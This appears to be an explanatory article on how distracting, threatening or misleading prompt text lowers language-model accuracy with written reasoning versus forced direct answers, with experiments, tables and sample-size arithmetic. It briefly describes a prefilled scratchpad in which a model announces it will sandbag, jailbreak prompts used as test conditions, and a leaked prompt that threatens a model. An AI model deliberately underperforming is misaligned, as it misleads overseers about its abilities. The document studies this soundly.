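# Why distracting prompts hurt language models' written reasoning more than their direct answers

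## Direct answers, reasoning traces and distractions

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a question, it can reply with the answer alone, or it can first write out its working, which researchers call a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Writing out the working usually raises accuracy on problems that take several steps. But in some experiments, text that the task does not need, such as a stray sentence, a threat or an emotional appeal, lowers accuracy when the model reasons in writing and hardly at all when it must answer directly. In other experiments, this difference disappears or reverses.

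### How a model produces an answer

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in all the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the slightly longer text. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) describes generation as this same loop of predicting and appending. Each new token therefore depends on

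P(next token | prompt, all tokens written so far).

Everything to the right of the bar is input, including the user's question and any text the model has already written. The network processes both with the same mechanisms. A reasoning trace therefore becomes input once the model writes it, whether or not what it states is correct.

A direct answer has no such intermediate text, so the model has to work everything out inside the network before the first answer token. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes text through a fixed stack of L layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that information travels at most L steps in one run through the stack, called a forward pass. A trace of T tokens gives the model T passes in sequence, and the written tokens carry results from one pass to the next. According to *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through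 Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), a transformer can do a vast amount of parallel work in one pass, but it can do only a little serial work unless it writes intermediate text.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, which excludes even deciding whether a long string contains an odd number of ones. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of size T can. The experiments in *Ceiling of a Task* support this on a small scale. Small transformers learned to multiply out sequences of elements of a finite group, and with a chain of written steps they were right at every length. When the experimenters erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. A model that relies this heavily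 on its own trace can lose much of its accuracy if something unhelpful gets into the trace.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses prompts that include a problem in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many apples they have together. The irrelevant sentence is "Liz has 4 peaches." To answer directly with 12, the model must calculate that Anna has 7 apples, add Elsa's 5 and leave out the peaches, all before it writes anything. With a reasoning trace, the model might first write that Anna has 2 + 5 = 7 apples, then that 5 + 7 = 12. When it writes the final answer, the 7 and the sum are already in the text.

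But if the trace had opened with Liz and her 4 peaches, that sentence would also be in the text, and a later step might add the 4 and get 16. A derailment occurs when a distraction enters the trace and later steps build on it. The model might instead write that peaches are not apples and move on, which it has no room to do in a direct answer. So, based on the mechanism alone, a trace could make a distraction either more or less harmful.

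### Thinking mode

At first, users got a trace by asking for one, typically with a phrase like "Let's think step by step". Many newer models have a built-in thinking mode, in which they write a long trace before the reply, often inside a marked-off block. Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, has thinking and non-thinking modes in one network. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the developers trained it on examples with and without thinking, and users can switch modes with short flags in the prompt. The model can also answer from an unfinished trace, so users can cap the amount of thinking.

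To switch the mode off, the chat software writes an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, and the model, trained on such examples, responds directly after it, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. The model may still write out a solution before its final answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) uses a similar trick, filling the block with one sentence to the effect that the thinking is over, and a written solution still comes between the block and the final answer. To get only the answer, an experimenter has to either ask for it alone, which may not work, or write the opening of the reply so that only the answer can follow.

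### Kinds of added text

Results for one kind of added text may not carry over to another. The mildest kind is neutral irrelevant text, which has no bearing on the question and does not appear to. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is". This lowered the network's score for "Berlin" by 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, which cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a third relative to any word whose score did not change. A longer sentence about computers lowered the score by 2.3.

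Distracting text tends to do more damage when it resembles the question by sharing its topic, names or range of numbers. When Shi and colleagues added off-topic sentences to arithmetic problems, the model they mainly tested solved 80.7% of them with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 63.1% when the added sentences were on-topic. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that accuracy falls and traces get longer as the distraction becomes more similar to the question. Making the distraction longer did not lengthen the traces, so similarity seems to matter more than length. A similar sentence can also help by demonstrating the task. In the capital-city example, adding "The capital of France is Paris." raised Berlin's score by 1.8.

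Misleading information, which is false text about the task such as "The capital of Germany is Munich," lowered Berlin's score by 2.6. A model that then answers "Munich" has used the false statement. This is a different error from losing track of the question, so it makes sense to count the two separately.

A user might also use threats or emotional wording, such as warning the model that it will be deleted if it answers wrongly or pleading that a job depends on the result. These statements contain no facts about the problem, but they concern the consequences of the answer, so they might change how the model approaches the task as well as which numbers it uses.

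### The 2023 study and what became of it

In GSM-IC, the best-known early test of distraction, Shi and colleagues took 100 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and used templates to add one irrelevant sentence at a time, which gave 58,052 variants. On a sample of 4,000, OpenAI's code-davinci-002 with step-by-step reasoning got 72.4% right, against 95.0% on the originals. It got every sampled variant right for only 6 of the 100 original problems. In one variant, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the added sentence says her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The model copied the neighbour's purchases into its trace and then calculated Maria's spending on twelve bars a year instead of six. The researchers had picked problems that at least one of their methods could solve, so some decline was likely with any rewording, but that selection cannot explain why on-topic sentences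 lowered accuracy more than off-topic ones.

Newer models largely handle tests of this kind well. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on the hardest GSM-IC distractions did not fall as the models reasoned for longer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 rerun of GSM-NoOp, a similar test whose added clauses sound as if they might matter. With all the clauses included, scores dropped about as much as they had in 2024. A second AI model then screened the clauses and judged only 117 of 945 to be truly irrelevant. On those, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a test of 117 questions could easily miss a small real loss. One of the rejected clauses was "though last month they were on sale for €12 each", which might make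 a careful human hesitate too.

Some models still have this weakness. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant or padded context at several levels, and gpt-4o-mini failed in cases that gemini-2.5-flash handled. Stronger models also show the effect when there are many distractions. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built synthetic five-step problems with up to fifteen irrelevant statements. GPT-4.1 got every step right in 26% of the problems with one irrelevant statement and in 2% of those with fifteen.

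### Measuring the damage

Two quantities are enough to compare the two ways of answering:

Distraction cost = accuracy on the clean prompt − accuracy on the same questions with the distraction added

Asymmetry = distraction cost with written reasoning − distraction cost with direct answers

In a made-up example, a model that reasons in writing answers 90 of 100 questions correctly on clean prompts and 78 when the prompts include a distraction, a drop of 12 points. When it answers directly, it gets 60 and 57, a drop of 3 points. The asymmetry is 12 − 3 = 9 points. A positive asymmetry means only that the distraction lowers accuracy more when the model reasons in writing. In this example, written reasoning is still more accurate than direct answering on the distracted prompts, by 78 to 57.

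In GSM-IC, distractions lowered code-davinci-002's accuracy by 22.6 points, but the study can't be used to calculate the asymmetry between written reasoning and direct answers, because every method it tested wrote out steps or a program. Qu and Gomes (2026) tested both in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. They gave models 5,000 grade-school problems, once asking them to answer without showing any reasoning and once asking them to think step by step. They then added neutral filler without numbers, neutral filler with numbers, or a clause that sounds like part of the problem. The asymmetries below are calculated by subtraction from their figures.

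| Model and added clause | Direct accuracy (%) | Cost | Written accuracy (%) | Cost | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, none | 24.1 | | 95.0 | | |
| Filler without numbers | 23.7 | 0.4 | 94.1 | 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Filler with numbers | 17.4 | 6.7 | 89.8 | 5.2 | −1.5 |
| Question-like clause | 14.0 | 10.1 | 78.0 | 17.1 | +7.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 12.5 | | 85.9 | | |
| Filler with numbers | 7.9 | 4.6 | 78.3 | 7.6 | +3.0 |
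| Question-like clause | 6.2 | 6.3 | 55.6 | 30.3 | +24.0 |

In both models, the question-like clause lowers written accuracy by clearly more points than direct accuracy. This gap should be read cautiously because direct accuracy was low to begin with. Llama's was only 24.1% on clean prompts, so it could not have fallen by more than 24.1 points. Relative to clean prompts, Llama lost 42% of its direct accuracy and 18% of its written accuracy, while Gemma lost 50% and 35%, so the clause hurt direct answers more in proportion. The clauses are also of the same type as those in GSM-NoOp, so part of the drop may come from models interpreting an ambiguous problem in a reasonable way.

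An average effect near zero can also hide substantial changes in both directions on individual questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words in front of benchmark questions and sampled each question repeatedly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, gpt-5.4 without reasoning lost only 2.1 points on average, but the worst-affected tenth of the questions lost 26.2 points, while other questions became easier. Step-by-step prompting made these changes smaller. For gpt-4.1 on the same test, it reduced the average change per question, up or down, from 4.3 points to 1.3, which is hard to reconcile with any simple claim that writing makes models more distractible.

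### Reading or writing

Even if distractions were firmly shown to hurt written reasoning more than direct answers, that would not show when the damage happens. When a model answers directly, distractions can only affect it while it reads the prompt, but that can be enough to lower its accuracy. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the network's internal state at the last position of a distracted prompt with the state from a run without the distraction. This recovered an average of 97.6% of the lost accuracy across four tasks.

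When a model writes a reasoning trace, it is harder to tell when the distraction does its damage, because the model attends to the prompt again for every token it writes. Qu and Gomes replaced the internal representation of a distracted question with that of a question containing harmless filler, then let Llama write its reasoning. Swapping in the early layers, up to layer 22 of 80, fully restored the probability of the right answer, while swapping at layer 36 did almost nothing. They conclude that the distraction corrupts the model's plan of which operations to carry out somewhere between those layers. But those layers run again for each written token, so the result shows where in the network the damage occurs more clearly than when it occurs.

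A distraction could do its damage while the model reads the prompt or while it writes its reasoning. If the damage happens during reading, direct answers should suffer too, and removing the distraction from the reasoning trace should help little. If it happens during writing, the loss of accuracy should depend on what the model writes in the trace, and removing the distraction from the trace should restore accuracy.

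## The threat experiment and the problem of measuring a direct answer

To find out whether a distraction does more harm when a model reasons in writing, an experimenter has to run the same questions with and without the distraction, both when the model writes out its reasoning and when it answers directly. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, did this on a small scale with two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Haiku and the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and posted the results on a forum with plots and code. Adding threats to the prompts lowered accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning, but not when they had to answer at once.

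### What Roger did

Roger took 100 questions from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects; GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions; and MATH, a set of competition problems with free-form answers. He set the temperature to 0, which makes the software pick the most probable token every time, so he got one answer per prompt. He counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

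For the direct answers, he wrote the opening of the model's reply himself, a technique called prefilling. After an opening such as "The answer is (", the model will almost always write a letter next. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling to skip preambles and enforce strict formats.

Roger had seen people threaten models, hoping to get better work out of them, and he wanted to know whether this backfires. One of his threats was that the model would be fired. The other was much harsher and came from Windsurf, an AI code editor made by Codeium. Willison (2025), in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, describes finding it inside the installed app. The prompt tells the model that it is an expert coder who desperately needs money for a mother's cancer treatment, that Codeium has graciously let it pretend to be an AI, that its predecessor "was killed for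 not validating their work themselves", and that good work will earn it $1 billion. A Windsurf engineer replied that the prompt was only for research and development and that no product used it. Willison published the text on 25 February 2025, so Roger probably ran his experiment after that.

The Windsurf text combines a threat with an emotional appeal, a bribe and a job description that does not fit a chemistry question. Any of these could affect accuracy, so the threat of being fired is a cleaner test.

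Roger also tried other odd prompts. Two gave the model a cause to work for: accurate answers would help with the "race to the top", or would help achieve a world where the strongest thrive. Two more put 10,000 letters before the question, either all "a" or random. He also started the model's reply with a "hidden scratchpad", written in the model's voice, stating that it would either do its best or sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose. This text sits where a reasoning trace would normally be, so even a forced answer comes after some distracting text in the model's voice. Other conditions made the request look harmful, which usually led to refusals, or used known jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. The jailbreaks distracted Haiku a lot and Sonnet slightly.

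Overall, the added text distracted Haiku only when it reasoned in writing, and had little effect on Sonnet. The results made Roger less worried that strange prompts would spoil research on misuse, or on models that researchers deliberately give a bad trait in order to study it. He also became less confident that threats always hurt performance, which he regretted because he thinks threatening models is a bad idea for other reasons. He thought the experiment was morally fine because the threats were common and empty, but he would be more careful with smarter models and more realistic threats.

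A reader asked whether anything in the traces explained how the threats lowered accuracy. The post does not analyse the traces, so it does not show the cause. The model may have dwelt on the threat in its reasoning, or it may have reasoned well but given its answer in a format that the scoring did not recognise.

### Little to lose

Low direct accuracy creates a floor effect here, and it also complicated the comparison by Qu and Gomes. Models forced to answer hard mathematics problems directly are rarely right, so distraction can lower their accuracy only slightly, however harmful it is.

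In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show how low direct-answer accuracy can be. They tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 398 problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH benchmark. Median accuracy was 77.2% with written reasoning and 22.3% when the models were forced to answer directly. The researchers also tested some larger models.

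If a distraction spoiled one right answer in ten regardless of how the model answered, median accuracy would fall by 7.7 points with written reasoning and by 2.2 points with forced answers. The drop would be 5.5 points larger with written reasoning, even though the distraction spoiled the same share of right answers in both modes. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for other models.

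| Model | Forced accuracy (%) | Written accuracy (%) | Asymmetry if one right answer in ten goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 29 models | 22.3 | 77.2 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.6 | 68.9 | +4.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.9 | 90.4 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 56.6 | 97.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen4-Max | 83.9 | 98.9 | +1.5 |

The problem nearly goes away for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship model, which Ariel and colleagues tested on 100 questions with its thinking mode off. It gets most of these questions right even when it has to answer immediately, so its accuracy has plenty of room to fall whether or not it writes out its reasoning. Roger's two models are much older, and Haiku, which showed the effect, is the weaker one.

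On multiple-choice tests the floor is higher, because guessing among four options gives 25%. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/4.

If a model knows a share k of the answers to a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, a distraction that makes it lose a share d of what it knew lowers its accuracy by ¾ × d × k. With d = 0.2, a model that knows half the answers drops from 62.5% to 55%. A model that knows a tenth of them drops from 32.5% to 31%, a difference too small to notice in 100 questions.

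GPQA questions often take several steps to solve, so forced answers may be close to guesses. MMLU is a fairer test because a model can answer many of its questions by recalling a fact. If threats lowered written accuracy on MMLU but not forced-answer accuracy, that would be better evidence for an asymmetry than the same pattern on MATH.

One way around the floor is to take only the questions that the model gets right in both modes on the clean prompt, and count how many it gets wrong in each mode when the distraction is added. But this exaggerates the harm to direct answers, because some of the correct ones were lucky guesses, and even a harmless change to the prompt can change a guess. Testing a harmless rewording of the prompt as well would show how many of the losses come from this. Another option is to compare odds instead of percentage points, which can change the size of the asymmetry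 and even its sign.

The floor can only explain why forced answers did not get worse. It cannot explain why accuracy fell when the models reasoned in writing.

### Refusals and format errors

The threat could have caused that fall without making the reasoning worse. Exact matching marks a refusal as wrong, along with a right answer in the wrong form. A model that writes freely can object to the threat, play along with the story about the cancer treatment, or end with a sentence that the marking program cannot parse. A forced reply leaves less room for this because the experimenter has already written the words that introduce the answer. So a threat that changed only the form of the reply could lower accuracy with written reasoning but not with forced answers, which is the pattern Roger found.

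Roger pointed out that exact matching can produce scores below chance, which he put at 25% on MMLU and GPQA and about 2% on MATH. A model that guesses at random should get about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so a score far below that suggests refusals or unreadable answers more than bad reasoning.

Requiring answers in a particular format can greatly lower a model's measured accuracy. Ariel and colleagues scored answers in two ways. Strict scoring accepted a correct answer only inside a marked box, while content scoring also accepted it in other forms. On GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, the choice hardly mattered when models reasoned in writing, with a median accuracy of 91.9% under strict scoring and 92.1% under content scoring. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, the medians were 51.9% and 78.6%, and one model's accuracy differed by 77.1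 points between the two methods. Human raters checked 215 answers that only content scoring had accepted and judged 98.1% of them correct.

Prefilling the reply does not always prevent format errors. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash got 19.8% on the forced BIG-Bench Hard questions with strict scoring and 65.8% with content scoring. It often added stray symbols to the letter of its chosen option, or wrote out the option's text instead of the letter. Such errors can make the asymmetry look larger or smaller than it is. To rule them out as an explanation, an experimenter would have to count refusals, unreadable answers and wrong answers separately, for both clean and distracted prompts.

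### What 100 questions can show

An experiment with few questions can mislead even if every answer is graded correctly. Each question scores 1 if the distraction turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and 0 otherwise. The drop in accuracy is the average of these scores. If the distraction flips 15% of the answers in each mode, about equally in both directions, the variance is about 0.15 per question. With 100 questions, the standard error of the drop, which is its typical sampling error, is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 percentage points.

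The asymmetry is the difference between two distraction costs, so it has more sampling error than either of them:

standard error of the asymmetry = √((0.15 + 0.15)/100) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 10.7 points on either side of the estimate, so an observed asymmetry of 8 points would be compatible with a true value of zero or of 18.

An experiment that is meant to detect an asymmetry of 5 points needs many more questions. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, the number is

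n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.30 / 0.05² ≈ 940.

These calculations assume that whether a question flips with written reasoning is independent of whether it flips with a direct answer. Some questions, though, are probably prone to flipping in both modes. If the flips had a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would fall to 4.6 points and the number of questions to about 660. A negative correlation would raise both. Anyone with the results for each question can calculate the standard error directly, without assuming a correlation.

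Pooling Roger's three benchmarks gives 300 questions and a standard error of 3.2 points, under the same assumptions, so an asymmetry would have to reach about 6 points to be statistically significant. His experiment could detect a large effect of threats, but it could easily miss a moderate one or exaggerate it.

A loss that is detectable in only one mode is also not enough to show that the modes differ. Suppose a threat lowers the score by 8 points with written reasoning and by 2 points with direct answers, on 100 questions. The first loss is about two standard errors from zero, while the second can't be distinguished from zero. But the asymmetry is 6 points with a standard error of 5.5, so it can't be distinguished from zero either. The result also wouldn't show that direct answers are safe, since a true loss of 9 points would be within the margin of error.

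Roger also made many comparisons. Leaving out the jailbreaks, he tested eight kinds of added text on two models and three benchmarks, which gives 48 possible asymmetries. Even if distractions hurt both modes equally everywhere, two or three of the 48 would be significant at the 5% level by chance. A pattern that recurs across benchmarks is more convincing than a single large gap. The threats have some support of this kind, because Roger describes the effect as general to both of them, but they share the same questions and clean prompts, so an unlucky draw of questions would affect both.

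Ariel and colleagues ran every condition under 24 randomly drawn prompt templates, because small changes in wording and layout are known to change accuracy. But two threats are too few to separate the effect of being threatened from the effect of those particular sentences. Larger tests of emotional prompts average over more wordings, such as the 11 used in one test that Ariel and colleagues list.

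### Asking for an answer and forcing one

Roger was right to use forced answers, which are less common than one might expect. Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons between written reasoning and direct answers. In 16 of them, the model could still write out its reasoning in the supposedly direct condition. The experimenters asked for the final answer, showed examples that contained only answers, or simply posed the question.

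To measure how much this matters, Ariel and colleagues gave each of their 29 models the same questions under three conditions. In the first, they asked the model to think step by step. In the second, the requested direct answer, they asked for the final answer without any working. In the third, the forced direct answer, they made the same request but also wrote the opening of the answer box into the reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens. The models came from five families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, Phi and Qwen) and had up to 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Any thinking mode was off.

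In one MATH-500 problem, the task is to find the number by which 10 should be multiplied to divide it by 2/3. A Qwen model told to give only the answer wrote 84 tokens, explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and arrived at 3/2. The forced reply was "10 × 3/2", which is wrong because the correct answer is only the multiplier. With step-by-step reasoning, the model wrote 218 tokens and got it right. If an experimenter had counted the 84-token response as the direct answer, the model would seem to have solved the problem without reasoning.

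When asked for a direct answer, the models wrote more than 16 tokens 43% of the time on GSM8K and MATH-500 and 32% of the time on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, the rate ranged from 0% to 100% across models. A stricter request helped only somewhat, as models told not to show any working under any circumstances still gave long replies a third of the time.

Some long replies contain no reasoning. Ariel and colleagues had another AI model read 2,525 of the requested answers and check each for a step towards the answer that the question did not state. It found one in 63% of the long replies on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard. The other long replies mostly repeated the question or added other padding. At most 1% of the short replies contained such a step. So roughly a quarter to a third of the requested answers on the two mathematics benchmarks were not direct answers.

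These hidden traces raised accuracy. On MATH-500, the long replies were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for step-by-step reasoning on the same questions. Short requested answers were right 24.3% of the time, close to the 27.9% for forced answers to those questions. The models were also more likely to write at length when a question was hard, which is where reasoning can help most.

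The two kinds of direct answer can give very different results, as they did for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate of the study's 36 models on both mathematics benchmarks. On the 398 problems from MATH-500, asking it to think step by step raised its accuracy by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The 2.7-point gain understates how much written reasoning helps it with competition mathematics, because it gave long replies to 79% of the requests for the answer alone. The other AI model read 80 of Qwen4-Max's long replies to mathematics questions and found reasoning in every one.

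### How a requested answer hides the asymmetry

The same mixture can conceal an asymmetry. Let w be the share of requested answers in which the model reasons anyway. Suppose that a distraction has its full written cost in those answers and its full direct cost in the others. Then

cost with requested answers = w × written cost + (1 − w) × direct cost,

and subtracting this from the written cost gives

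measured asymmetry = (1 − w) × true asymmetry.

If w is 0.43, a true asymmetry of 10 points is measured as 5.7 points. If w is 0.79, as it is for the long replies of Qwen4-Max, it is measured as only 2.1 points. A smaller measured asymmetry also takes many more questions to detect. With the flip rates assumed earlier, detecting a true asymmetry of 5 points takes about 940 questions with forced answers, but about 21,000 with requested answers and w = 0.79. The MATH benchmark has only 12,500 questions.

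The formula is based on a correction that Ariel and colleagues tested for the gain from reasoning. They multiplied the gain over forced answers by 1 − w to predict the gain over requested answers. For Qwen4-Max this gave 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 they measured. The correction also worked fairly well across the mathematics benchmarks, but it failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about facts from Wikipedia, where an answer can be long just because it is a long name. The formula is rougher still when applied to distractions, because models do not choose at random which questions to reason about.

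A distraction might also change w. Suppose that a model gets 80% of questions right when it reasons and 30% when it does not, and that it reasons in 40% of its requested answers. Its requested accuracy is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50%. If a threat makes the model terser, so that it reasons in only 20% of them, requested accuracy drops to 40%. Neither the reasoning nor the direct answers have become less accurate, but direct answering appears to lose 10 points while written reasoning loses none, so the measured asymmetry is −10 points. A threat that made the model write more would make direct answering appear to improve.

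Something like this happens with harmless additions to the prompt. When Ariel and colleagues put five solved examples showing only the answers before each GSM8K question, the share of long requested replies dropped from 43.7% to 4.0%. Requested accuracy fell by 5.67 points on average, while forced accuracy, which does not depend on the model's tendency to reason, rose by 2.87 points. An experimenter who used only requested answers would have concluded that the examples made the models worse at answering directly, when the examples had mostly stopped the models from reasoning.

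Qu and Gomes also requested direct answers rather than forcing them, but hidden reasoning probably did little to distort their figures. Llama-3.3-70B got only 24.1% of their clean problems right in the direct condition. On similar problems, Ariel and colleagues found that the closely related Llama-3.1-70B got 54.1% right when direct answers were requested and 33.8% when they were forced. Llama-3.3-70B's low score suggests that it was mostly answering directly.

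Forced answers have drawbacks too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote at length in only 4% of its requested answers on MATH-500, so the two kinds of direct answer should have given about the same accuracy. With content scoring, it got 36.2% when asked for the answer and 50.7% when its reply was started for it. The prefilled opening evidently helped for some reason other than removing reasoning. Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither method isolates the effect of reasoning. But forced accuracy was much steadier, with the models' average staying between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings of the request, including one that did not mention working at all.

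### Repeating the test on current models

Researchers can no longer simply rerun Roger's code on Claude 3 Haiku. Anthropic retired the model on 20 April 2026, and requests to it now return an error (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). Researchers can apply for continued access to some retired models.

Moving the experiment to Anthropic's newer models is harder still. Users cannot turn off thinking in Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, or in Claude Opus 5.5, and Fable 5 also rejects prefilled replies. Requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, the small model released in October, can fail if they contain a prefill or set the temperature. Ariel and colleagues found that the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now reason by default and do not accept requests with reasoning off.

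An experimenter can still ask such a model for the answer alone, but the model may reason in its thinking block before it gives a short reply. Counting the tokens in the visible reply would miss this. Anthropic now reports how many thinking tokens each response used, so an experimenter could select the responses that used none. However, the model would probably skip thinking on the easier questions, and a threat might change which questions those are. The traces are also less accessible than they were for Roger. Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, only a summary if the user asks for one, so even a careful rerun could not fully show how the threat affected the trace.

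Some models, which Ariel and colleagues call decision models, score a fixed set of options in one pass and return no text. Their answers are truly direct, but the models produce no written reasoning to compare them with.

The original design still works on open-weight models, because anyone who runs the software can write the opening of the reply. Mistral's interface and Alibaba's interface for Qwen4-Max also accept a prefilled reply. Qwen4-Max is the most attractive of these models for rerunning the threat experiment, because its forced accuracy of 83.9% on MATH-500 leaves plenty of room for a drop, which Haiku's may not have. The 398 problems that Ariel and colleagues used would be too few to detect a 5-point asymmetry if threats flipped 15% of the answers, but threats may flip fewer answers in a model this accurate. If they flipped 5% in each mode, about 310 problems would be enough.

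## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

A built-in thinking mode makes it easy to test the same network with and without a long reasoning trace. Several research groups have done this with distracting prompts, and others have compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. These groups turned the thinking mode off, asked for a short reply or did not ask for an explanation, so the model could still reason in its visible text, whereas Roger forced it to answer directly.

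### What models write with thinking off

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, measured how often six models, including three sizes of Qwen3, reason with thinking off or at its lowest setting. The models answered yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and another AI model checked whether the text before each answer contained an inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. It found inferences in 5% of the yes/no replies, 46% of the multiple-choice replies and 99.7% of the open-ended ones. When the researchers also told the models to answer without any reasoning, these rates fell to 0.1%, 5% and 62%.

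The rate also depends on the subject. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B reasoned in 4% of its replies to humanities questions and 60% of its replies to science and mathematics questions. The form of the question matters even when the content stays the same. When Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numerical answers so that they asked whether a proposed answer was correct, the model's rate dropped from 87% to 37%.

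They also forced direct answers from four of the models by starting the reply with an open answer box. Average accuracy fell from 77.7% to 59.9% on the multiple-choice questions and from 83.8% to 32.8% on the open-ended ones. Some of that drop came from the format, because the models sometimes left the box empty or unclosed, and only the first box counted. Even so, a model with thinking off can be far more accurate than when it has to answer immediately.

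With reasoning switched off, models still give a mixture of direct answers and short reasoning on multiple-choice tests, so the experiment understates any difference between how much distracting prompts hurt written reasoning and how much they hurt direct answers. On open-ended mathematics problems, models give almost no direct answers even with reasoning switched off, so the experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

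### Extra snippets beside science questions

In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SciAux from 6,828 multiple-choice questions about science and language. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote six snippets of background: two helpful, two on the same topic but irrelevant, and two misleading. One question is whether it is a paradox or an apostrophe to say that nobody goes to a certain restaurant anymore because it is too crowded. For this question, an irrelevant snippet correctly defines hyperbole, and a misleading one wrongly defines a paradox as just an exaggeration for emphasis.

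The researchers tested Qwen3-8B and Tencent's Hunyuan-7B. They turned off Qwen's thinking with a software setting and Hunyuan's with a flag in the prompt. Neither method forced the model to answer immediately. Qwen3-8B probably still reasoned in some of its replies with thinking turned off, judging by what Lei and colleagues found for other Qwen3 models.

Either irrelevant snippet lowered Qwen's score by about 0.8 points with thinking off and 1.5 points with it on. The two misleading snippets lowered it by 10.2 and 12.0 points with thinking off, and by 16.4 and 18.9 points with it on. With this many questions, chance cannot explain the gap between modes for the misleading snippets. The smaller of the two gaps would be more than seven standard errors from zero even if the four runs behind it were independent samples.

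With thinking off, Hunyuan gained 3.2 points of accuracy from one irrelevant snippet and 2.7 from the other, while with thinking on it lost about half a point. Almost all of this 3 to 4 point difference comes from the gain with thinking off. The snippets may have reminded a weaker model of useful facts about the topic, or led it to reason more often in its visible reply. The two misleading snippets lowered its accuracy by 0.4 and 6.6 points with thinking off and by 11.9 and 14.5 points with it on.

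The large asymmetries therefore come from misleading information, not mere distraction. The prompt presents the false definition of a paradox as background, and a model that relies on this definition can reason correctly from it and still choose the wrong option. More reasoning may simply make the model apply the definition more consistently.

It is also unclear whether irrelevance caused the small losses. With thinking on, one of the helpful snippets lowered Qwen's accuracy by 1.9 points, more than either irrelevant snippet did. In the restaurant question, this snippet correctly defines an apostrophe, but "apostrophe" is the wrong answer. Perhaps any added text that does not concern the right answer lowers accuracy by a point or two.

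Thinking made Qwen more vulnerable to a single false statement, but it also let Qwen benefit more from other text that diluted or corrected that statement. Adding a helpful snippet to a misleading one raised Qwen's accuracy by 9.6 points with thinking off and 13.1 points with it on. Adding an irrelevant snippet instead raised accuracy by 2.7 points with thinking off and 4.4 points with it on.

### Points and odds

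Losses in percentage points are hard to compare when the two modes start from very different accuracies. On clean questions, Qwen got 86.35% right with thinking off and 96.22% with it on. When a model is nearly always right, few of its answers are close enough to being wrong for a small disturbance to change them, so a one-point loss at 96% can reflect a stronger disturbance than the same loss at 86%.

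Odds take this into account. The odds of error are the share of wrong answers divided by the share of right ones:

odds of error = (100 − accuracy) / accuracy.

The first irrelevant snippet raised Qwen's odds of error from 0.158 (13.65/86.35) to 0.169 (14.48/85.52) with thinking off, and from 0.039 (3.78/96.22) to 0.056 (5.27/94.73) with thinking on. The table also gives the approximate number of wrong answers out of 6,828.

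| Thinking | Wrong, clean | Wrong, with snippet | Cost (points) | Odds of error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 932 | 989 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| On | 258 | 360 | 1.49 | 1.42 |

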